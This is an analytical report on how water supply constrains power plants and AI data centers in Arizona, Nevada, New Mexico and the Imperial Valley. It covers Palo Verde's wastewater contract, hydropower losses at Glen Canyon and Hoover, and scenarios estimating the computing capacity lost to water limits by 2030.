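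A 36-mile pipeline carries water to Palo Verde from a treatment plant in Phoenix. The manager of Palo Verde's water supply says the nuclear plant uses 70,000 acre-feet a year (Berles 2022, *Staying cool in the desert*). If the reactors average 90% of full output, that is about 690 gallons per megawatt-hour. The nuclear plant consumes nearly all the water it takes, because it sends the salty remainder from its cooling towers to evaporation ponds.

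Wastewater is a fairly secure supply in a drought because people keep using showers and toilets even when cities restrict lawn watering. Palo Verde's two reservoirs hold enough water for about 12 days in the hottest months, so a longer pipeline failure in July could be a greater danger than a dry year.

Palo Verde nuclear plant's contract for cooling water runs through 2050, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Huge nuclear plant in Arizona desert seeking new sources of water* (2022). It raised the price from $53 an acre-foot in 2010 to $300 in 2025. Reliable Plant's *Contract provides Palo Verde nuclear plant with power production cooling water* reported that the five cities selling the water also received $30 million up front.

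Since January 2026, the price per acre-foot has depended on how much water Palo Verde uses in a month. Berles expected the plant to pay about twice the 2021 price for some of its water in seven months of the year, and 2.7 times the 2021 price in the other five. The plant spent more than $12 million on water in 2021, and Berles expected the cost to double by 2030. Even $24 million a year would come to only about 70 cents per megawatt-hour, around 1% of the electricity price assumed earlier for a Phoenix data center.

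Competition for wastewater could matter more in the long run. Palo Verde uses more wastewater than Phoenix's three planned purification plants would turn into drinking water. The cities can't easily take the water back while the contract lasts, but they will have good reasons to ask for much more money, or refuse to sell, if Palo Verde's owners want to run it beyond 2050.

APS, which operates Palo Verde for its seven owners, is already looking for cheaper water. City of Goodyear's *Resolution No. 2026-2526* (2026) contains an agreement, drafted for a June council vote, under which Goodyear would pay APS to take brackish water left over from the city's treatment works for use at the plant. The supply would start at 1.7 million gallons a day (1,900 acre-feet a year) and could rise to 3.3 million (3,700 acre-feet), about 5% of what Palo Verde uses.

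Goodyear's water contains at least six times as much dissolved salt as the wastewater. Palo Verde drains its cooling towers when the salt reaches roughly 27,000 to 30,000 parts per million, so it could evaporate only about three-quarters of Goodyear's water and would have to discard the rest. The agreement also covers discharge from industrial cooling towers in Goodyear, which could include those at data centers.

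Dry cooling would be much harder because Palo Verde's three reactors together release about 8 GW of waste heat. The plant and Sandia National Laboratories built a pilot system in 2022 that uses high-pressure carbon dioxide to carry heat away, but Berles described dry cooling only as a possible supplement to the existing towers.

### The Redhawk expansion

Redhawk, a gas plant near Palo Verde, gets treated wastewater through the same pipeline and treatment works as Palo Verde. The original contract, as summarized in Justia's *Agreement for Transportation and Treatment of Effluent*, let Redhawk use spare capacity in Palo Verde's system. Trout Unlimited (2024), a conservation group, lists Redhawk's 2022 withdrawals as 1,536 million gallons, or 4,700 acre-feet. At 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, that would support an average output of almost 880 MW.

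APS is adding eight gas units with a combined capacity of 397 MW and wants to finish them by fall 2027. State regulators approved the expansion in October 2024. APS's *Redhawk Power Plant Expansion Project* describes the units as a source of power for late afternoons and evenings, when solar output falls but demand stays high.

The Sierra Club, which opposes the expansion, says in *ACC Pushes More Dirty Fossil Fuels at Expense of Consumers* (2024) that the new units would pump up to 300 acre-feet of groundwater a year. If they used 140 gallons per megawatt-hour, like Ocotillo's new turbines, that would be enough to generate about 20% of their maximum annual output, which is plausible for units that mostly cover evening peaks. The new units would use much less water than the existing plant, but they would draw it from an aquifer.

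### How much water Phoenix's data centers use through the grid

Hager reported for KJZZ in October 2026 that most of the water demand from data centers near Phoenix comes from generating their electricity. Bluefield Research (2026) expects power plants to account for 72% of data centers' water consumption nationally by 2030.

Good measurements are scarce because Arizona's utilities don't have to report much about their water use. Trout Unlimited found 2022 figures for only 16 plants, and 85% of the total came from one, the Apache station next to SpaceX's proposed site. Apache's figure is 318,000 acre-feet, more than four times what the far larger Palo Verde plant uses. It is almost certainly an error or includes the same water counted repeatedly as it recirculates, so the statewide total is useless.

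*Drained by Data*, a 2025 study by the investor group Ceres, gives the best-known estimate for Phoenix. It estimates how much water 124 built and planned data centers would use for cooling and electricity. Phoenix New Times reports the main results in *Phoenix data center water use could jump 900% in 6 years*.

| Ceres' estimates for Phoenix | Current use (acre-feet a year) | Use in six years (acre-feet a year) |
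|---|---|---|
| Cooling on site | 1,200 | 11,000 |
| Indirect use, such as generating electricity | 8,900 | 44,500 |

The 44,500 acre-feet equals 14.5 billion gallons. The estimates of current use add up to about 10,100 acre-feet, close to Bluefield's higher figure of 10,200 for Arizona's data centers in 2025. This supports the earlier suspicion that that figure includes water used by power plants.

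Ceres' projection is plausible as an average for the grid. If the region's 10.8 GW of operating and planned campuses ran at 60% of capacity, they would use about 57 million megawatt-hours a year. The projected 14.5 billion gallons would then average 255 gallons per megawatt-hour, which is reasonable for a mix of nuclear, gas, coal and solar power.

#### Porter's criticism

Sarah Porter of the Kyl Center told Phoenix New Times that Ceres should have accounted for falling water use per megawatt-hour as utilities add renewable energy. Ceres replied that its report acknowledges efficiency improvements in power generation.

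The trend Porter described is real but may be slower than she expected. Around 2021, APS projected that the water consumed to supply its customers would fall 41% between 2020 and 2035, partly because it planned to retire coal units. Walton (2026) reports in *APS expects sales to double by 2041* that the utility now plans to use coal until 2038 and expects its electricity sales to double by 2041. If sales double, water use per megawatt-hour would have to fall by half to keep total consumption level.

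Porter also objected to Ceres' comparisons with cities. Ceres estimated Scottsdale's residential water use at about 7.2 billion gallons a year, while Porter said the city delivers 32.5 billion. Ceres had used a national household average, which made data centers' water use look larger relative to an Arizona city's than it is. Porter's complaint that Ceres used gallons to frighten people is weaker, since the study also included figures in acre-feet.

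A grid-wide average can also be misleading, because a new data center doesn't make every power plant produce more. Palo Verde already runs near full output, so it would use about the same amount of water without the data center. The additional water depends on which plants utilities build, run harder or keep open to meet the new demand. The table shows several possibilities for the 8.5 GW of planned campuses near Phoenix, again assuming they average 60% of capacity.

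| Source of the additional electricity | Additional water (acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas with dry cooling | 270 |
| Solar panels and batteries | About 4,000 |
| Combined-cycle gas with cooling towers | 27,400 |
| Coal plants that would otherwise have closed | 94,600 |

The actual mix will probably include several of these, so Ceres' projected increase of 35,600 acre-feet could be too high or too low. An acre-foot of city wastewater used at Palo Verde also doesn't have the same effect as an acre-foot from a rural aquifer that households share. Grist notes that power plants are often in rural areas, where they may rely on groundwater.

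#### A much larger number

Ceres' *Water Behind the Watts* (August 2026) examined the water used to power data centers in seven states, including Arizona. It estimated 3.4 trillion gallons for 2024, rising to between 4 and 8 trillion by 2030, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*.

These figures measure withdrawals and include hydropower. According to Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers*, California accounts for almost 1.4 trillion gallons because it relies heavily on dams. But water that passes through a dam's turbines continues downstream, where farms and cities can still use it. The 3.4 trillion gallons therefore isn't comparable to the 14.5 billion for Phoenix, and it greatly overstates how much water data centers take from other users.

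### Less power from Glen Canyon and Hoover

Drought reduces a dam's electricity output because less water passes through the turbines and the water falls a shorter distance. The Packer's *U.S. Imposes Deep Colorado River Water Cuts to California, Nevada and Arizona* reported that Lake Powell stood at 3,519 feet in August 2026. That was 29 feet above the minimum power pool of 3,490 feet, below which Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity. The autumn storms have since added about 22 feet.

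Glen Canyon can produce 1,320 MW when the lake is full. At the lake's current level, the shorter drop limits output to roughly 800 MW, and there isn't enough water to sustain that all day. Releasing 6 million acre-feet a year through a drop of about 400 feet would generate around 2.2 million megawatt-hours, an average of 250 MW.

Hoover Dam, whose full capacity is about 2,080 MW, could lose much of its power long before Lake Mead falls to 950 feet, the minimum level for generating electricity. Twelve of the dam's 17 main turbines are older models, and the Bureau of Reclamation has warned that it would have to shut them down below about 1,035 feet to avoid damage. The shutdown would cut the dam's capacity from about 1,300 MW to about 380 MW. Lake Mead was only about 7 feet above that threshold in late November, and the Bureau expects it to be 12 to 20 feet below it by next summer.

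| | Glen Canyon | Hoover |
|---|---|---|
| Full capacity (MW) | 1,320 | 2,080 |
| Approximate capacity with the lakes at recent levels (MW) | 800 | 1,300 |
| Next critical lake level (feet) | 3,490 | 1,035 |
| Capacity below that level (MW) | 0 | 380 |
| Estimated average output over a dry year (MW) | 250 | 300 |

Hoover could still generate most of its usual energy with five turbines, since 380 MW is more than its average output in a dry year. But it could no longer save water during the day to produce a lot of power in the evening. That flexibility is especially valuable in the Southwest, where air conditioners keep running after sunset, when solar farms stop producing.

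#### Who buys the power and what replaces it

The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency, sells the electricity from the Glen Canyon and Hoover dams. Glen Canyon's customers are mostly small-town utilities, rural cooperatives and tribes in several western states. More than half of Hoover's power goes to Southern California, about 23% to Nevada and 19% to Arizona. Hoover's largest customer is the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which uses the electricity to pump Colorado River water to the coast.

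When the dams produce less, these customers have to buy power elsewhere, usually at a higher price. Solar farms can cover much of the daytime shortfall, but gas plants and batteries must cover the evenings. A rural cooperative may then compete for power with a utility that needs it for data centers. Generating the replacement power takes little water. If wet-cooled gas replaced all of Glen Canyon's 2.2 million megawatt-hours, it would consume about 1,350 acre-feet a year.

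If Lake Powell fell below its minimum power pool and Hoover lost its older turbines, the region would lose about 1,700 MW of generating capacity. That is around 10% of the combined record demand of Phoenix's two main utilities and a fifth of the capacity of the data centers planned near Phoenix, though the loss would be spread among customers in several states.

Utilities can build enough capacity to replace the lost hydropower. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC 2026 summer preparedness workshop highlights* (2026) reports that APS added more than 1,550 MW of solar and storage and about 175 MW of gas in a year. But APS expects its peak demand to grow by 3.4% a year, or nearly 290 MW based on its 2026 forecast peak of 8,468 MW. Replacing the lost hydropower would take almost as much new capacity as six years of that growth.

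A sudden loss during a heatwave would be more dangerous. APS (2026) warned the Interior Department in March that abrupt changes at the two lakes could create "cascading reliability risks during extreme heat events". APS was arguing for predictable river rules, but the concern is reasonable because Hoover's flexibility is most useful on hot evenings, when gas turbines lose some output and dry-cooled data centers need extra electricity.

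### What holds up new power plants

Demand for electricity has grown much faster than the supply. State utility commissioner Kevin Thompson told Axios that within four to five years, utilities would need to double a system that took more than a century to build. In Buckeye, where Tract plans its campus, the mayor told Grist that "the trick now is getting enough power".

Water has affected the design of some power plants, but there is little evidence that it has stopped any in Arizona. Salt River Project's plan to expand its Coolidge gas plant came closest to failing. Regulators refused it twice in 2022 and approved a revised version in 2023. The plant uses groundwater, according to the Energy and Policy Institute's *Power plant water use data is hard to come by*, but the objections in the Sierra Club's *ACC Approves SRP Gas Plant Expansion and APS Settlement Deal* (2023) concern air pollution,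 health and effects on neighbors.

| Project | Effect of water | Main obstacle or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ocotillo rebuild | New turbines and hybrid cooling cut water use per megawatt-hour by 84% | Operating |
| Coolidge expansion | No clear effect | Approved after two refusals over other issues |
| Redhawk expansion, 397 MW | Up to 300 acre-feet of groundwater a year | Approved, but also needed an air permit |
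| Desert Sun, 1,280 MW | No known effect | Needs a new gas pipeline |
| Saguaro expansion, 720 MW | No known effect | State hearing due to start December 7, 2026 |
| Project Jupiter's gas plants, New Mexico | Public concern over well water | Replaced by fuel cells, with gas pipeline and permit problems also involved |

Gas supply is the clearest limit on Desert Sun, a power plant APS wants to build near Gila Bend, southwest of Phoenix. APS's *Reliability upgrades* gives 2028 as the expected start of construction, and the pipeline company doesn't expect to finish the plant's supply line until late 2029. More cooling water would not let the plant open sooner.

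Transmission has also influenced where APS builds. Its *April 26 RPAC Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe an option to move two of Desert Sun's planned turbines to Saguaro, an existing plant with grid connections. APS is now seeking approval for two new units there, according to its *Saguaro Power Plant Expansion Project*.

New turbines are another bottleneck because manufacturers have several years of orders waiting. APS plans to avoid part of this delay by converting retired coal units at its Cholla plant to burn gas, which would add 380 MW. DiGangi's *APS to convert retired coal units, adding 380 MW of natural gas* (2026) reports that the utility cited "the long timelines for adding new generation" as a reason. APS also chose gas over nuclear in large part because it needed power soon, according to its *July 26 RPAC Meeting Minutes* (2026).

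This urgency could increase water use. Cholla's converted units would probably still make steam in their old boilers. Ocotillo's former gas units also worked this way, and they used about 900 gallons per megawatt-hour. If Cholla used water at that rate and ran at 30% of capacity, it would consume about 2,800 acre-feet a year. For the same electricity, a new combined-cycle plant with cooling towers would need about 600 acre-feet, and a dry-cooled one almost none, but either would take longer to build than converting Cholla.

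## What water changes in forecasts of computing capacity

A forecaster needs to know how often water limits stop a data center project, and how much they delay the projects that go ahead or reduce their computing capacity. Both can be roughly estimated from the disputes from Phoenix to Santa Teresa. The table compares the six places, with Nevada split in two because its northern and southern regions have different rules.

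| Place | Capacity | Water sought (acre-feet a year) | Water obtained (acre-feet a year) | Main obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Phoenix | 2.3 GW operating, 8.5 GW planned | 2,000 at Tract's campus, very little at dry-cooled sites | Available within city and state limits | Electricity | Redesigned or unaffected, with one project stopped at its site |
| Project Blue, near Tucson | 286 MW in the first phase | 1,910 for two sites | 96 | City's refusal to supply water | Redesigned and delayed |
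| SpaceX, near Willcox | 6 GW | 7–10 | Undecided | Electricity and a county permit | Pending, with dry cooling planned |
| Las Vegas | 426 MW operating, 414 MW planned | Almost none at new sites | Ordinary city supply | Electricity, with new evaporative cooling banned | Redesigned |
| Reno area | 287 MW operating, 6 GW planned or under construction | 4,800–35,900 for projects in the utility's plan | Up to 4,000 from the pipeline, plus older supplies | Electricity | Unaffected so far |
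| Imperial Valley | 330 MW | 880 | None | Environmental review, after the water refusal | Delayed |
| Project Jupiter, Santa Teresa | Up to 2.45 GW | About 1,100 for gas plants, then 30 without them | Enough for construction | Air permit and gas pipeline | Redesigned and delayed, mainly over power |

Water alone did not stop any of these projects. Developers could nearly always use less water by changing the cooling system. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (Gaster, 2026) describes cooling with almost no water as only a bit more expensive.

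The cases differ in when developers learned that they would have to do without water. Companies in Las Vegas now design for the ban from the start. Beale found out after it had chosen a cooling system for Project Blue, and it may have lost Amazon as a customer when it changed the design. A strict rule known in advance slightly reduces computing power, while a late refusal can delay a project by a year.

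These cases are not a random sample, so the share that ran into trouble is a poor guide to the average project. Disputed projects are easier to find because they produce lawsuits, public hearings and news stories. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counts 28 data centers under construction on 16 campuses in Arizona, most of which have attracted far less attention than Project Blue. However, the cases also omit developers that gave up before applying, because they leave no record.

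### How current forecasts treat water

Most forecasts of data center growth leave water out or treat it only as an environmental effect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report for the US government estimated water and electricity needs through 2028 (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), extends the electricity forecast to 2030 but has no new water estimate. It projects that American data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

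That forecast estimates electricity use from expected shipments of chips and servers. It doesn't account for sites that fail to get power, a permit or water. The report acknowledges this omission, and its conclusion lists water among the things that might constrain growth. It also projects that the average PUE of AI data centers will barely fall, from 1.145 in 2024 to 1.136 in 2030, so it doesn't allow for a broad switch to less energy-efficient cooling in hot places.

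The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that world data center electricity demand will roughly double, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The agency considers faster near-term growth less likely because of shortages of memory chips, grid connections, gas turbines and capital. It also mentions public opposition, which would include disputes over water, but it doesn't list water supply as a bottleneck.

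Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, says in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that power determines where companies build and that other factors matter much less. The article discusses water only as an environmental impact. A Bloomberg analysis described in KJZZ's *AI-driven data centers are growing in the drought-stricken Mountain West, analysis finds* (2025) similarly found that water availability was one of the last things operators considered.

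Han and colleagues cite a December 2025 projection by the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics that within five years, water will matter more than access to power in choosing data center sites. This is hard to reconcile with the southwestern cases, in which developers gave up water more easily than electricity. The projection is more plausible where a utility is short of treatment capacity and several sites have enough power. Water could then determine which site a company picks without reducing how much it builds overall.

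Epoch AI also tracks individual sites with satellite images and permits, so its data indirectly reflect some effects of water limits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the database includes a planned data center only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished. A project that loses its water before breaking ground is never counted, and one that pauses later gets a new completion date. Deducting capacity for water limits from these projections would therefore count some delays twice.

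Completion dates are also uncertain for reasons other than water. A stormwater permit for Project Jupiter gives December 2027 as the end of construction, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year as a precaution. The extra year pushes back 1,750 MW of forecast computing capacity, and it might be longer than the entire delay at Project Blue.

### The Southwest's share of capacity

The Southwest, defined here as Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and the Imperial Valley, has an estimated 4% of existing American data center capacity. Data centers operating in Maricopa County and Nevada have a combined capacity of about 3 GW. Smith and colleagues' growth rates imply that American data centers will use about 302 TWh in 2026, which requires 69 GW of capacity at their assumed 50% use of grid connections. Arizona, Nevada and New Mexico have 215 of the country's 3,755 data centers, or 6%, in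 the counts that KJZZ reported.

Those figures cover all data centers, and the region's share of AI computing is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's data center hub lists 99 AI sites worldwide with 15.7 GW of computing power. Texas has the most, with 15, and no southwestern state is in the American top five. One of the region's operating AI sites is west of Phoenix, where Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* estimates 202 MW of computing power. Microsoft trained one of its own models there. Epoch AI thinks its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30% to 79%, so it probably misses other AI sites in the region.

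The Southwest's share of planned capacity is larger.

| Planned or under construction | Total power (GW) |
|---|---|
| Metropolitan Phoenix | 8.5 |
| Nevada | 6.4 |
| SpaceX, near Willcox | 6.0 |
| Project Jupiter | 2.45 |
| Imperial Valley | 0.33 |
| Project Blue, first phase | 0.29 |
| Total | About 24 |

At a PUE of 1.2, 24 GW of total power leaves 20 GW for computing. Developers won't build all of it by 2030, and some of it may never have a customer. The calculations below assume that without water problems, half of this capacity (10 GW) would open by the end of 2030.

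Ostrovsky calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of the 649 TWh. With overhead included and grid connections used at half their capacity, that comes to a similar total of about 93 GW. At a PUE of 1.2, a 100 GW total would include about 83 GW of computing, and the Southwest's 10 GW would be 12% of that.

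This is three times the region's present share of all data centers, so it probably overstates how much depends on southwestern water. Project Jupiter is a firmer example because it is already under construction. A September copy of Epoch AI's data, published by Globaia (2026), projected 35.7 GW of computing capacity by the start of 2030 at the sites it tracks worldwide. Jupiter's 1,750 MW would be about 5% of that.

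### Water for 10 gigawatts

Suppose all 10 GW of computing runs at 80% load on average and uses full evaporative cooling, with a WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour:

- 10 million kilowatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 70.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year
- 70.1 billion kilowatt-hours × 1.8 litres = 126 billion litres
- 126 billion litres ÷ 1.233 million litres per acre-foot = about 102,000 acre-feet

AI data centers typically run at 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's hub, so 80% is at the high end. At 60% load, the total would be about 77,000 acre-feet.

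Arizona uses roughly 7 million acre-feet of water a year, so 102,000 acre-feet is about 1.5% of the state's use. It is also 13% of the 760,000 acre-feet that Arizona loses from the Colorado River in 2027, and 80% of what cities and industrial users with canal contracts lose. The state could free up that much water by retiring farmland, but the cities would struggle to supply it themselves. These comparisons are based on all 10 GW being in Arizona, although some of it would be in Nevada and New Mexico.

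Meeting demand on hot days would be harder for the cities. Han and colleagues estimate that each 100 MW of data center capacity needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day at peak, which implies 50 to 250 million gallons a day for 10 GW. Phoenix uses about 300,000 acre-feet a year, or an average of 268 million gallons a day. With full evaporative cooling, the data centers could therefore require enough pumps, mains and treatment plants to deliver nearly as much water as Phoenix uses on an average day.

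| Cooling for 10 GW of computing | Water on site (acre-feet a year) | Compared with Arizona's 760,000 acre-foot cut | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaporation, WUE of 1.8 | 102,000 | 13% | None |
| Hybrid, WUE of 0.15 | 8,500 | 1% | Little |
| Dry, with fewer computers installed | About 150 | 0.02% | 0.8 GW all year |
| Dry, with computers slowed on the hottest afternoons | About 150 | 0.02% | 0.8 GW for about 175 hours |

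The dry-cooled figures apply the 8% loss estimated earlier for a site with a fixed grid connection. Slowing the computers only on the hottest afternoons cuts the loss to the equivalent of about 16 MW running continuously. The 150 acre-feet figure assumes the sites use water at Project Jupiter's expected rate.

The table leaves out the water used by power plants. At a PUE of 1.2, the 10 GW would need about 84 million megawatt-hours a year, and wet-cooled gas plants would consume around 52,000 acre-feet of water to generate that electricity.

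### Three scenarios to 2030

All three scenarios start from 10 GW of computing capacity in the Southwest and 83 GW nationally at the end of 2030. They apply the same 8% loss from dry cooling, on the assumption that operators install fewer computers. They also assume that half of the capacity that moves to another region has opened there by the end of 2030.

The other assumptions are judgments based on the cases. Under "present cuts," the federal rules for 2027 and 2028 continue, 0.3 GW (about one Project Blue) is delayed past 2030, and half of the remaining capacity switches to dry cooling because of water. Under "deepest federal cuts," a shortage of 3 million acre-feet is allocated by strict priority, which would leave the Central Arizona Project without water. Under "widespread refusals," the present cuts continue, but councils and counties reject half of the planned capacity regardless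 of its cooling system.

| Share of the 10 GW | Present cuts | Deepest federal cuts | Widespread refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped and not replaced anywhere | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Moved out of the region | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Delayed at the same site until after 2030 | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the rest that switches to dry cooling because of water | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Under current water cuts, 0.2 GW of the 10 GW planned for the Southwest moves elsewhere and 0.3 GW is delayed past 2030. Half of the remaining 9.5 GW switches to dry cooling and loses 8% of its capacity, or 0.38 GW. The Southwest therefore ends 2030 with 0.88 GW less than planned. The national shortfall is 0.78 GW, because half of the capacity that moved has opened elsewhere by then.

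| Computing at the end of 2030 | Present cuts | Deepest federal cuts | Widespread refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the Southwest (GW) | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Lost nationally (GW) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Delayed nationally (GW) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| National shortfall as a share of 83 GW | 0.9% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Equivalent national delay if capacity doubles every year | 5 days | 14 days | 24 days |
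| Equivalent national delay if capacity grows 22% a year | 17 days | 48 days | 83 days |

The last two rows express missing capacity as a delay. If capacity doubles every year and a fraction *f* is missing, the country reaches a given level log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) years late. Ostrovsky reports that data centers' power needs have roughly doubled each year. Smith and colleagues expect the grid connections of all data centers to grow by 22% a year, and at that slower rate the same shortfall means a longer delay.

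Even the widespread refusals have a small national effect compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Smith and colleagues' range for 2030 runs from 20% below their central estimate to 30% above it. The effect on the Southwest is much larger, leaving the region with about half the computing it would otherwise have.

The losses in gigawatts are proportional to the starting capacity, so if all 20 GW of planned computing would otherwise open by 2030, widespread refusals remove 7.4 GW nationally. If the national total is still 83 GW, that loss equals seven weeks of growth at the doubling rate. If operators slow their computers on hot afternoons instead of installing fewer, the national shortfall with present cuts falls by half, to about 0.4 GW.

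The scenario with the deepest federal cuts is the least certain. The next set of river rules won't apply until 2029, so only projects opening late in the decade would be fully affected. The dams would also generate less electricity, which could delay even campuses that need no cooling water. The 10% delay is meant to allow for this.

Existing data centers could be more exposed to water limits than new ones, because operators can't quickly replace an evaporative cooling system. Microsoft (2025) says its existing Arizona sites use evaporative cooling for less than 40% of the year and buy water from the City of Goodyear and the utility EPCOR. If all of the region's existing computing capacity, about 2.5 GW, had to switch to dry cooling and lost 8%, the shortfall would grow by 0.2 GW.

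The effect on national computing capacity also depends on what else is scarce. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last at least through the end of 2027. While chips are the main constraint, a company that loses a site in Arizona can install the same chips at another site with power, so the country loses very little capacity. Each lost site does reduce capacity once powered sites are the main constraint. The scenarios assume that powered sites are the main constraint, so they probably overstate the losses in the next year or two.

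### Moving to West Texas

Companies can move AI computing fairly easily because distance hardly affects the service. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas takes about 12.5 milliseconds to reach New York, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer. When choosing sites for Stargate, its program of very large data centers, OpenAI reviewed 300 proposals from 30 states, according to the campaign group MediaJustice (2025).

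Three of the seven American Stargate sites that MediaJustice lists are in Texas, two of them around Abilene in the west of the state. The first Abilene campus already draws 824 MW for computing. Microsoft is working with the developer Crusoe on a 900 MW site next door, and a 2 GW campus in neighboring Shackelford County should be complete by late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Together these campuses total about 3.7 GW, more than the 3 GW that leaves the Southwest in the scenario with widespread refusals.

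Groundwater law is looser in Texas than in Arizona's Active Management Areas. Under Texas's rule of capture, landowners can generally pump the water beneath their land even if a neighbour's well goes dry. Local groundwater districts can require permits and limit pumping, but they don't cover the whole state. In areas without one, a developer wouldn't have to retire a farm, as in the Willcox basin, or persuade an irrigation district to accept a new customer, as in the Imperial Valley. The rule of capture doesn't apply to rivers, which Texas allocates mostly by prior appropriation.

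The right to pump is of little use where groundwater is scarce, and in parts of West Texas it is scarce or salty. COMPASS's *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a white paper from a University of Texas research consortium, argues that water is now a central engineering and policy problem for the state's data centers.

Groundwater law probably didn't attract Stargate to Abilene. Epoch AI used satellite images to identify the cooling units there as air-cooled chillers, which don't evaporate water. The campus has on-site gas generation and will later rely more on the Texas grid, which has abundant wind power. A company moving there from Arizona might use the same cooling system and benefit mainly from easier access to power and fewer local restrictions.

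Moving still takes time. Crusoe planned to build 1.2 GW at Abilene in about two years, and a company arriving now would also need land, permits and power. Many developers in Texas generate their own electricity from gas, but turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. The IEA estimates that developers relying on their own gas plants have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their data centers need, so a 1 GW campus would require 1.3 to 1.7 GW. The scenarios therefore assume that only half of the relocated capacity opens by the end of 2030.

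A relocated project can also fail for the same reasons as the original. Cleanview reports that permitting problems have delayed data centers across the country that have their own power plants. One of them is Project Jupiter, which Cleanview expects to miss its 2027 target.

### What companies don't disclose

The weakest assumption in the scenarios is the share of data centers that switch to dry cooling because of water. Some would have chosen dry cooling anyway, and companies rarely say why they picked a design. The national shortfall with present cuts would be 0.4 GW if none of the capacity switched because of water, and about 1.2 GW if all of it did.

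Published water figures don't show how much water will limit computing capacity. In *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, Koomey found that seven of the twenty largest data center operators report no water usage effectiveness (WUE), the water used onsite per unit of energy consumed by computing equipment. The others report company-wide averages, which can hide heavy use at desert sites, and they almost never separate reclaimed water from drinking water. Amazon Web Services funded the study and had the lowest WUE in it, though the authors say they kept full control of the analysis.

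The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, found that withdrawals at individual sites range from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day. An average is therefore a poor guide to a particular campus. Even Epoch AI, which studies cooling equipment closely, lists Project Jupiter's cooling as "unknown", although Epoch's satellite images showed work starting on chiller plants in February 2026.

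Utah's HB 76 would fill some of these gaps. As Bean describes it, the bill would require developers to report, before construction, how much water they expect to use and how they plan to treat, discharge and reuse it. Actual water use would be published each year. With both figures, a forecaster could check whether sites use as much water as expected and work out which ones evaporate it. Bean doesn't list peak daily use among the bill's requirements, so utilities might still not learn how much capacity a site needs on the hottest day.

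The Colorado bill that failed in 2026 would have revealed less about individual sites, because it called for water reporting only in aggregate. (Bean lists it as HB26-102, though Colorado normally gives numbers that low to Senate bills.) But its WUE standard of 0.4 would have given forecasters an upper limit on water use. If 10 GW of computing met that standard at 80% load, it would use at most about 23,000 acre-feet a year. The bill would also have ended automatic zoning approval for data centers, so more negotiations over water would have taken place in public.

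Neither bill would show how many developers looked at a basin, decided there was too little water and went elsewhere. Utilities could help by publishing the number and size of the water requests they receive, including those that developers withdraw before applying for a permit.
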